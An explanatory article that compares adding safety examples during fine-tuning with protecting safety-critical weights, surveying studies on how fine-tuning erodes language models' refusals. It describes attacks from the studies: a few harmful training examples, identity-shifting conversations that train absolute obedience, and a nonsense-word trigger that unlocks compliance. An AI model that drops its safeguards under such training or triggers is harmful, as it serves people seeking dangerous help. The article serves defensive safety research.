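# Protecting safety-critical weights versus adding safety examples in fine-tuning: how the two compare

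## What is being compared

A chatbot's language model has usually been trained in two stages. First, the developer trains a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This produces the base model, which will continue almost any prompt, including a request for help with a crime. The developer then trains the base model on instructions with good answers, and often on judgements about which of two answers is better, until it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The result is called the aligned model.

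Many users add a third stage, fine-tuning, in which they continue to train an aligned model on a smaller dataset, such as medical questions or a company's own code, so that it does better at one job. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) are public, and some companies sell it as a service. But fine-tuning often makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

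Safety-data mixing is much simpler to implement than parameter protection. It adds examples of safe behaviour, mostly harmful requests paired with refusals, to the fine-tuning data and leaves the training procedure unchanged. Parameter protection requires estimating which weights are important for safety, then freezing them or limiting changes to them through projection or penalties.

### How harmless data erodes refusal

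In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The Llama run used the officially recommended settings, so careless training does not explain the rise, although a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made it worse. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students and trusts the original safety training without testing it again.

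Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on only 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, which at their batch size is 25 weight updates. The share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

These figures should be read with some caution because the training was harsh. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a developer who saw that score would discard the model. The Qwen result is harder to dismiss because the model lost most of its refusal behavior while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

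Fine-tuning on harmless examples, such as recipes and emails, can weaken refusals because it minimizes only the sum of $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$ over those examples. If none of them is a harmful request, nothing in that sum rewards refusal, and the weights can move in any direction that makes the new answers more likely. Guo and colleagues argue that the model still detects harmful requests afterwards, and that the damage lies in the late computation that turns detection into refusal. In one supporting experiment, they copied the final layer's internal state from the aligned model into the damaged one and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's state nearly determines the next word whatever the cause of the damage.

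The other evidence is better. In a model that had received extra safety training and then lost much of its refusal, forcing each answer to begin with "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. In another model, it cut them only from 85.7% to 34.9%. Training the damaged models on 10 safety examples brought the rate back to zero. It seems unlikely that so few examples could restore refusal if the models had lost the underlying distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

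*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several other explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety: alignment may govern only the first few words of an answer, depend on a sparse set of weights, or give way quickly because pre-training involved so much more data. These could all be partly true. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, two public instruction datasets. Safety fell far less than it did with the datasets' original answers, so the main cause must be something about the new content or its format rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

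The erosion is also not universal. Fraser and colleagues found it in every combination of two models and two datasets, with five random seeds for each. But Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) got mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, where they picked the version of each model that did best on the task. After training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the share of harmful responses rose slightly for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, from 5.1% to 6.9%. It fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen that had started out much less safe. A developer should therefore expect some loss of refusal from harmless data, but its size depends heavily on the model, the task and the training settings.

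### One problem, two constraints

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, state the shared problem compactly. Write $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the weights of the aligned model, $L_{\text{user}}$ for the loss on the user's task and $L_{\text{safe}}$ for the loss on safety examples. (A loss is a number that is low when the model gives the desired answers.) The aim is to find new weights $\theta^*$ that lower $L_{\text{user}}$ while keeping

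$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}}).$$

Plain fine-tuning, the control in every comparison, lowers the first loss and ignores the second.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, set two answers side by side. In the same notation, one is

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{user}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \le \epsilon_1,$$

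and the other is

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{user}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta - \theta_{\text{safe}}\| \le \epsilon_2.$$

The first formula limits how much the model's behaviour can change on a sample of safety examples, without restricting the weights themselves. The second limits how far the weights can move from those of the aligned model, on the assumption that a model with similar weights will behave similarly, and it needs no safety examples.

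Mixing is a soft version of the first formula. Suppose a developer adds 250 safety examples to 5,000 task examples and every example counts equally. Training then minimizes $(5000\,L_{\text{user}} + 250\,L_{\text{safe}})/5250$, which has the same solution as minimizing $L_{\text{user}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{safe}}$. The number of added examples therefore sets how much weight safety gets in training, and it also determines how much of the range of harmful requests the model sees.

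Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of safety for each approach. When safety examples are added to fine-tuning, the bound loosens as those examples diverge from the ones the original developer used, which outsiders often cannot get. When the weights are kept close to those of the aligned model, the bound is $\epsilon_2$, the limit on how far they can move, multiplied by a constant for how steeply the safety loss can change near the aligned weights, plus any safety gap the aligned model already had. If the loss is steep in some directions, even a small change to the weights can greatly reduce safety, and the collapse that Guo and colleagues saw after 25 updates suggests that this can happen.

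Practical protection methods therefore try to find the weights or directions that matter for safety and leave the rest free to change. Limiting how far the weights can move overall is cruder. In a small experiment with Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues found that this limit hindered task learning more than the constraint on the safety loss did. They used Orca, a general instruction dataset, in place of safety data, so the experiment tested how well earlier training in general is retained and doesn't show how either constraint would affect refusal.

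A penalty can also keep the model's outputs or internal activations close to the original model's while its weights change freely. This output or representation constraint is neither mixing nor parameter protection, though the same experiments often include it.

A developer's choice depends partly on how much work each method takes. Adding safety examples requires a file of examples and no new code. A protection method may require the base model's weights as well as the aligned model's, or an estimate of how much each weight matters. It usually also requires tuning a threshold or penalty strength. If a few hundred added examples keep the model just as safe, the more complex method needs some other advantage to be worth using. It might work where no suitable safety data exist, cause fewer needless refusals, reduce task performance less, or hold up better against hostile data.

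### LoRA

Many of the experiments use a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights untouched. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices in place of the full ones. Where a layer with weight matrix $W_0$ would turn an input $x$ into $W_0x$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 8, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, training adjusts 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million. After training, the developer can add the scaled product $BA$ to $W_0$, and the model runs as fast as before.

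LoRA freezes the original weights, but it is not parameter protection as defined above, because it does not distinguish changes that affect safety from those that don't. A model with the combined weights $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ can still comply with requests that the original model refused. LoRA does seem to slow the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with LoRA on Alpaca and measured a harmful-answer rate of 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than before fine-tuning, and 44.8% after 5,000. A protection method built on LoRA should therefore be compared with plain LoRA, because a comparison with full fine-tuning would credit the method with safety that comes from LoRA alone.

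### What the experiments measure

Three rates describe the finished model, and two quantities describe the data that went into it. The examples in the table use made-up counts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of harmful test requests that a judge says the model answered harmfully; lower is safer | 30 harmful answers to 500 harmful requests: 6% |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests, usually ones that look dangerous, that the model refuses | 20 refusals to 250 harmless requests: 8% |
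| Task score | Share of test items from the user's task that the model gets right | 110 correct answers to 500 maths problems: 22% |
| Harmful fraction | Share of the fine-tuning data made up of harmful requests with compliant answers | 500 such examples among 5,000: 0.1 |
| Safety dose | Number of safety examples added, also given as a share of the task data | 250 examples added to 5,000: 5% |

No single rate is enough to compare the two methods, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless. This shows up in its over-refusal rate and task score. A typical test of over-refusal is a harmless prompt that an oversensitive model would refuse, such as "how do I kill a frozen program?"

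ASR depends on the judge, which is nearly always another language model, so it is less objective than it looks. Qi and colleagues counted only responses given the worst of five grades, while Fraser and colleagues counted any response that gave substantial help with one of 440 unsafe instructions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used two judges, one for compliance and the other Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content. Compliance rates were generally higher than rates of unsafe content, since a model can respond to a dangerous request without saying anything dangerous. The difference between an ASR of 10% in one paper and 15% in another may come only from how responses were judged.

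Safety scores can also mislead when fine-tuning breaks a model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions until it answered many safety prompts with little more than a single letter. Llama Guard flagged many of those letters as unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful responses was 48.7%. Scores vary by chance too. Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning setup with different random seeds and got harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. A gap of a few points between two methods, each run once, is therefore weak evidence that either is safer.

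### Harmless data and data with harmful examples

The user data discussed so far contain nothing harmful. In the other recurring case, some examples show the model complying with harmful requests, because an attacker added them or because nobody checked the data. Very few such examples can be enough to make a model unsafe. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 10 harmful examples, for under $0.20, and the share of its responses that received the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

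Alssum and colleagues gave a Llama-2-7B base model their own safety training, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on three tasks, once with harmless data and once with data that was 10% harmful. After plain fine-tuning on maths problems, the attack success rate was 66.0% with harmless data and 76.7% with the harmful examples. For programming, the rates were 46.4% and 86.9%. For SST2, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, they were 6.2% and 78.3%. The choice of task therefore affected the attack success rate much more when all the data was harmless than when some of it was harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) similarly reports that, in two other models, LoRA on harmless maths data weakened refusal substantially, but less than direct training on harmful data did.

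Harmless data and harmful examples pose different problems for a remedy. When the data is harmless, the user's loss does not depend on whether the model refuses harmful requests. Weights that solve the maths problems and still refuse harmful requests may well exist, and the remedy only has to steer training towards them. Harmful examples put the user's loss in direct conflict with the safety loss, because the user's data trains the model to comply with the kind of request that the safety examples train it to refuse. Chen and colleagues' theoretical bound on lost task performance likewise grows where the two datasets share inputs but give different answers. A remedy for harmful examples has to override part of what the user asked the model to learn, so one that works on harmless data may not work here.

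Which case matters more depends on who controls the data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on records it has checked mostly faces the first case. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service controls the training procedure but not the data its customers upload, so it has to plan for both.

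## The case for adding safety examples

Both the hospital and the fine-tuning company can use safety-data mixing, because it changes only the training data. The hospital would add safety examples to its own records before training, and the company would add them to whatever each customer uploads. A customer can also add the examples on their own, without access to the model's weights.

### The recipe

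1. Choose a few hundred harmful requests that cover many kinds of harm. Public collections contain far more than this.
2. Write a refusal for each request, or have another language model write the refusals and check them.
3. Add some harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?", with ordinary helpful answers.
4. Put all of these in the same format as the task data and shuffle them in.
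5. Train as usual.

Step 3 is meant to keep the model from learning that a word like "kill" always calls for a refusal. It needs some care, because Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model on helpful answers to harmless requests it at first refuses can also weaken its refusal of harmful ones.

Written out in full, the weighted sum that training on the mixture minimizes is

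$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{user}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{safe}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a request, $y$ is the desired answer, and $D_{\text{user}}$ and $D_{\text{safe}}$ are the task data and the safety examples. Each term is an ordinary cross-entropy loss. If every example counts equally, $\lambda$ is simply the safety dose as a share of the task data.

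A developer can raise $\lambda$ without collecting new data by repeating the safety examples or multiplying their loss, but this doesn't widen the range of requests the examples cover. The weight can also change by accident. Some training programs average the loss over tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) instead of over examples. Refusals are usually short, so averaging over tokens gives them less weight than their share of the examples.

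### Teaching refusal and preserving it

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, using the recipe without step 3. They drew 2,000 random questions from Anthropic's public dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." It also wrote the safe responses, mostly refusals, and the researchers reviewed them. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA for four epochs.

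Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 added examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.5% to 5% of the task data) reduced it substantially, in line with Bianchi and colleagues' headline figure of 3%. General ability barely changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

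However, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples, the largest number tested, refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the safety data had too few harmless prompts of this kind, which is the reason for step 3.

Most of the safety results are average scores from a model that the researchers trained to rate harm from 0 to 4. That model also rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. After retraining it with 2,000 helpful examples, the researchers found the same pattern in the safety scores, and they also saw it in their own reading of the responses, so the improvement looks real. However, the three fine-tuned models all started as base models. The experiment shows that a small amount of safety data can teach refusal to a model that is learning to follow instructions, but it doesn't show that the same amount can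 preserve the refusals of an aligned model.

Qi and colleagues ran that test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had already aligned. They mixed examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data into three fine-tuning sets. The first had 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the second was Alpaca. The third had 10 "identity-shifting" conversations, which contain nothing harmful but train the model to play an absolutely obedient agent. The table gives the share of 330 harmful requests for which the model's response received the worst of five grades.

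| Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | No safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% | 91.8% | 10 added: 72.1%; 50: 26.4%; 100: 23.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0% | 87.3% | 3 added: 43.3%; 5: 40.0%; 10: 13.0% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% | 31.8% | 250 added: 21.8%; 500: 19.7%; 1,000: 22.1% |

In every test, adding safety examples left the model safer than plain fine-tuning did, but never as safe as it was before fine-tuning. On Alpaca, the best result reversed 12.1 of the 26.3 points of damage, a little under half. Increasing the number of safety examples from 250 to 1,000 made no clear difference, since the gap between 19.7% and 22.1% is only eight answers. Even 1,000 safety examples were equal to only about 2% of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples, but the similar results make it doubtful that adding slightly more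 would have restored the model's original safety.

Qi and colleagues suggest this may be because imitating a small set of refusals is less effective than OpenAI's original alignment of the model, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback to reward the answers that people prefer. They reported no task scores or over-refusal rates for these mixtures, so it is unknown whether the added safety examples made the model worse at its task or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

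The two experiments have different standards of success. Bianchi and colleagues compared their models with one that complied with nearly every malicious instruction, so there was a lot of room to improve. An aligned model refuses nearly all such instructions before fine-tuning, and mixing in safety examples succeeds only if it keeps the refusal rate near that level. The 3% that worked for a base model may not be enough to do this.

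### Choosing the examples

Some safety examples are more useful than others. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Pham, Thalanki and colleagues sorted the 2,483 examples that Bianchi and colleagues released by what the request asked and how the response handled it. Many were refusals of harmful requests, but the set also contained safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals, and ordinary exchanges such as a request to demonstrate cooking. In a preliminary test, they added 50 examples of one type at a time, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

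Pham and colleagues then had a language model label the examples by category of harm, and drew refusals evenly from the categories. They added the examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained LLaMA 2 7B on the mix with LoRA for three epochs. They tested the model on harmful requests from SALAD-Bench strengthened with attack techniques. Without safety examples, the attack success rate was about 58%. The next table compares drawing evenly from the categories with choosing examples at random.

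| Safety examples | Share of task data | ASR, random choice | ASR, refusals from every category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.75% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.25% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Choosing safety examples carefully helped most at 100 and 150 examples, where it lowered the rate by about seven points. By 500, the advantage was less than a point, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Adding more examples was also a good substitute for choosing them carefully, since 250 random examples gave a lower rate than 150 chosen ones. Selection therefore matters mainly to a developer who has very few examples or wants to use fewer to limit over-refusal.

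In the abstract, harmfulness falls by 41% with 0.05% additional data. In the results table, the 41% reduction comes from adding 100 examples, which is 0.5%, so the 0.05% is probably a slip.

The main model appears to have been a base model, so these results too are mostly about teaching refusal. Pham and colleagues also tested four other models with 50 and 100 examples. With 100 random examples, the harm score (0 to 4) was 1.80 for Llama 3 and 0.83 for its aligned version, Llama 3 Instruct. With 100 selected examples, the scores fell to 1.57 and 0.70. Selection seems to help aligned models as well, but the test had no run without safety examples, so it doesn't show how much safety the aligned model would have lost without them.

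### Lisa: alternating between safety and task data

Shuffling spreads the safety examples throughout training. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the safety examples separate from the user's data and alternates between the two. By default, it runs 100 updates on safety examples, then 900 on the user's data, and repeats this cycle until training ends.

Alternating between the user's data and safety examples did little by itself to reduce unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues gave a Llama-2-7B base model their own safety training, then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. The share of unsafe answers was 51.6% after plain fine-tuning, 46.0% when half the updates used safety examples, and 48.4% with the default split. They argue that during a long run of updates on the user's data, the weights drift towards values that suit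 only that data, and that a short run on safety examples doesn't bring them back.

Their remedy is a penalty on the distance the weights move within each phase. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights at the start of round $t$. The round approximately solves two problems in turn:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \tilde\theta_{t+1}\|^2.$$

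The safety phase starts from $\theta_t$ and ends at $\tilde\theta_{t+1}$. The task phase starts from $\tilde\theta_{t+1}$, with a penalty that grows as the weights move away from it. The constant $\rho$, 1 by default, sets the strength of the penalty. Because the reference point changes with every phase, the model can still move far from the original weights over many rounds. It does so only in short steps, which the safety phase keeps correcting.

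The penalty seems to reduce unsafe answers more than the safety examples do. Huang and colleagues averaged results over clean data and four mixtures with 5% to 30% harmful examples. Alternation without the penalty gave 46.1% unsafe answers and 95.2% task accuracy. The penalty without safety examples gave 32.5% and 87.0%, and the full method gave 39.6% and 94.8%. Adding safety examples to the penalty therefore recovered task accuracy that the penalty had reduced, but it also increased unsafe answers.

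Lisa's penalty restricts how far the weights can move, so Lisa's good results support combining safety examples with such a limit more than they support the examples alone. The penalty is not parameter protection in the sense used here, because it treats every weight alike.

### Dark experience replay: matching stored logits

Dark experience replay (DER) changes what the model learns from each safety example. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues developed it for image classifiers that learn a series of tasks and tend to forget the early ones (*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, 2020). The usual remedy is experience replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data applies the same idea, with safety as the old task.

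Alssum and colleagues adapted DER to safety. Before fine-tuning, they store a set of harmful prompts and refusals together with the aligned model's logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Fine-tuning then minimizes

$$L_{\text{DER}}(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\left[\|f_\theta(x) - z\|_2^2\right],$$

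where $B$ is the stored set, $z$ is the aligned model's logits for prompt $x$, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits. The second term is zero when the model scores every possible token exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

Logits carry more information than the text of a refusal. An ordinary safety example might teach the model that "I'm" should lead to "sorry". The logits also record how the aligned model ranked "unable", "afraid" and "happy" in the same place. Buzzega and colleagues match logits instead of probabilities because the conversion to probabilities discards some of this information. They also proposed a variant, DER++, which keeps the logit term and adds cross-entropy on the stored examples' correct labels:

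$$L_{\text{DER++}}(\theta) = L_{\text{DER}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

In the safety setting, the added term would be ordinary mixing.

DER trains the model to copy the aligned model's behaviour on the stored prompts, including any bad responses, so unlike ordinary mixing, it can't teach a base model to refuse. Alssum and colleagues found that DER gave the best balance of safety and task performance among the methods they tested. But DER is partly an output constraint, so that result doesn't automatically extend to adding a few hundred refusals and training on them with the ordinary loss.

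### The argument for mixing

The best argument for adding safety examples is that they train the model directly on the behaviour the developer wants. A developer who wants the model to refuse harmful requests can include examples of those refusals in the training loss. Parameter protection instead limits how far certain weights move, and other changes to the model can weaken its refusals even when those weights stay nearly fixed.

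Mixing in safety examples also counteracts damage as it happens, because their gradient grows as the model becomes less likely to refuse. If the model gives the correct next token probability $p$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that token's logit is $-(1-p)$. The magnitude of this derivative is only 0.01 when the model still refuses with $p = 0.99$, but it rises to 0.8 if fine-tuning lowers $p$ to 0.2. A safety example therefore interferes little with the task while refusal is intact.

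Mixing in safety examples also doesn't require estimating which weights matter for safety. A protection method's estimate may be wrong or go out of date as training proceeds. Buzzega and colleagues compared DER with penalties that hold important weights near their old values. DER did so much better that they doubted such penalties could prevent forgetting by themselves. They argue that a measure of importance from an early task can become unreliable later.

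That comparison used image classifiers, some of which learned 20 tasks in a row. Fine-tuning an aligned model involves only one change of task, so importance estimates have less time to go out of date. The result is a reason to expect replay to do well on safety, but this needs testing on language models.

Adding safety examples needs no new code and works even where parameter protection is impossible. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, the only training setting they controlled was the number of epochs. They couldn't freeze weights or penalize changes to them, but they could add refusals to the file they uploaded.

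### Objections and replies

Outsiders who mix in safety examples usually need substitutes for the original developer's examples. Substitutes weaken the guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved, but they are cheap. Pham and colleagues took harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and had GPT-4o mini write about 3,000 refusals, which cost roughly $0.70 and took about five hours. In a follow-up test, these refusals reduced attack success more than a random selection of BeaverTails' own safe responses did.

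The quality of safety examples is a bigger problem than their price. Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT-7b-chat often answered harmful requests with "I'm not sure what you're asking" instead of refusing. This was apparently because its training data included public conversations that Anthropic had collected to study helpful and harmless answers, where such replies are common. Someone should read at least a sample of the examples before training on them.

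Mixing may also protect less as training goes on. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. The attack success rate started at 1.5%. With mixing, it rose to 20.0% after 5 epochs and 38.5% after 20, compared with 28.5% and 45.0% for plain fine-tuning. This may be because the model memorizes the safety examples. Their loss would then fall close to zero, and training on them would no longer strengthen refusals, even if the model were getting worse at refusing other requests.

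Zhang and colleagues propose a competing method, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in mixing in safety examples. They trained for twenty epochs, far more than the one to four that the other researchers used on Alpaca. But the rate was already 20.0% after five epochs, which is a poor result for an aligned model. A developer who needs long training could try more varied safety examples, or stop once task performance levels off.

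They also found that the best balance between the two losses depends on the task, with a wide range of weights working for code and only a narrow one for maths. They write the loss with weight $\alpha$ on safety and $1-\alpha$ on the task, which is the formula above with $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. However, they say that raising $\alpha$ improves the task and harms safety, while the formula implies the reverse. They probably swapped the labels, which wouldn't affect the finding that the best weight varies. So mixing does have a setting to tune, though a developer who simply shuffles the data together may not notice it.

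The most serious objection is that a few hundred examples can't cover every kind of harm, or even every wording. When Bianchi and colleagues wrote the safety examples as questions instead of instructions, the model complied more often with harmful instructions on the same topics. In a more extreme case, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 ordinary safety examples and 100 harmful requests that ended in three nonsense words and were paired with compliant answers. The safety examples taught the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests, and only 4.2% of these got answers graded most harmful. When the nonsense words were added, 63.3% did.

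The evidence for safety examples is better in ordinary use, where no attacker has deliberately built in a weakness. Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples reduced harm on several test sets from other sources, including one on hate speech. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, 500 random safety examples cut the success rate of reworded attacks from about 58% to 8.7%. Developers can also choose examples on topics where refusals are known to weaken. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning did the most damage to refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning.

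Safety examples on one topic may also preserve refusals on others. If Guo and colleagues are right that fine-tuning mainly damages a late step between detecting harm and refusing, then training that step on some harmful requests should help with others. The direct test would be to leave a whole category of harm out of the safety examples and measure refusals in that category after fine-tuning. Neither Bianchi and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues did this, so it is uncertain whether examples about burglary and fraud would also preserve a model's refusal to help with, say, a biological weapon.

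## The case for protecting the weights

The aligned model's weights already reflect what its developer taught it about refusal, which is far more than a few hundred safety examples can cover. If a method could identify the weights that matter for refusal and protect them during fine-tuning, the model might still refuse harmful requests on topics the safety examples leave out. Freezing blocks all change to the chosen weights, a penalty raises the training loss when they change, and projection removes the part of an update that appears dangerous.

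### Freezing: SPPFT

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B). Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that a few consecutive layers near the middle are mainly responsible for recognizing harmful requests. Their method, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), finds those layers and freezes them.

The search looks at the vector (the list of numbers) that each layer produces at the prompt's last position. Every prompt ends with the same template text, so this vector is identical for harmless and harmful questions when it enters the first layer. By the last layer, it leads to an answer in one case and a refusal in the other. To find where the two diverge, the researchers did the following:

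1. They ran ordinary and harmful questions through the model, 100 of each, and recorded the last position's vector after every layer.
2. They drew 500 random pairs of two ordinary questions, and 500 pairs of an ordinary and a harmful one. At each layer, they averaged the angle between the two vectors in a pair.
3. They noted the layers where the ordinary-harmful pairs began to differ more than the ordinary pairs, up to the point where the gap levelled off. This gave a first estimate.
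4. They multiplied the weights in that range by a constant such as 1.15 and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-looking questions the model now refused.
5. They moved the upper end of the range one layer at a time, then the lower end, and kept the range that produced the most refusals.

Steps 4 and 5 measure over-refusal because an aligned model already refuses nearly all harmful requests, so scaling would barely change that number. Llama-2-7b-chat refused 169 of the 721 questions before scaling. Scaling layers 9 to 14 raised the count to 237, and extending the range above layer 14 lowered it. Extending it down to layer 6 instead raised the count to 297, but adding layer 5 cut it to 189. The safety layers in this model are therefore 6 to 14.

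Freezing the safety layers is simple. Fine-tuning normally computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weight to lower the loss. Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT) skips this update for the safety layers and trains the rest of the model as usual.

Li, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned four aligned models on harmless conversations from a public finance dataset and tested them on 520 harmful questions before and after. The share of questions the models would answer rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points with SPPFT, which freezes the safety layers, and by 25.5 points with full fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose from 5.8% to 9.6% with SPPFT and to 44.4% with full fine-tuning. Scores on the finance task were about the same with both methods.

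Training fewer weights doesn't explain SPPFT's advantage, because freezing other groups of consecutive layers did not preserve refusal. Freezing an equal share of scattered "safety-critical" neurons, identified in earlier research, didn't preserve it either, and Llama-3 still answered 43.7% of the harmful questions. However, the main comparison was with full fine-tuning, so SPPFT's advantage might be smaller against plain LoRA.

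It is also unclear why freezing these layers works. Li, Yao and colleagues think the layers detect harmful intent, but Guo and colleagues place the damage after detection. If Guo and colleagues are right, SPPFT freezes a part that would not have been damaged and leaves the vulnerable part free to change. Perhaps the middle layers do more than detect harm, or perhaps the models in the two studies failed in different ways.

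### Penalizing: elastic weight consolidation

A penalty lets every weight move but makes some movements more costly than others. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They wanted one network to learn several tasks in a row. Alssum and colleagues apply it to refusal by treating safety as the first task and the user's data as the second. Fine-tuning then minimizes

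$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{safe},i})^2.$$

The sum runs over all the weights. $\theta_{\text{safe},i}$ is the value of weight $i$ in the aligned model, and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the weight's entry in the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight:

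$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta = \theta_{\text{safe}}}.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the safety data and $y$ is an answer drawn from the aligned model. $F_i$ is large if a small change to weight $i$ would noticeably alter how likely the model is to give its usual refusals. Suppose one weight has $F_i = 10$, another has $F_i = 0.1$, and both move by 0.02. With $\lambda = 1$, the first adds 0.002 to the loss and the second adds 0.00002, so fine-tuning can change the second weight much more freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the weights that matter more.

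The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If $A$ is the safety data and $B$ is the user's data, and the two are independent, then

$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B).$$

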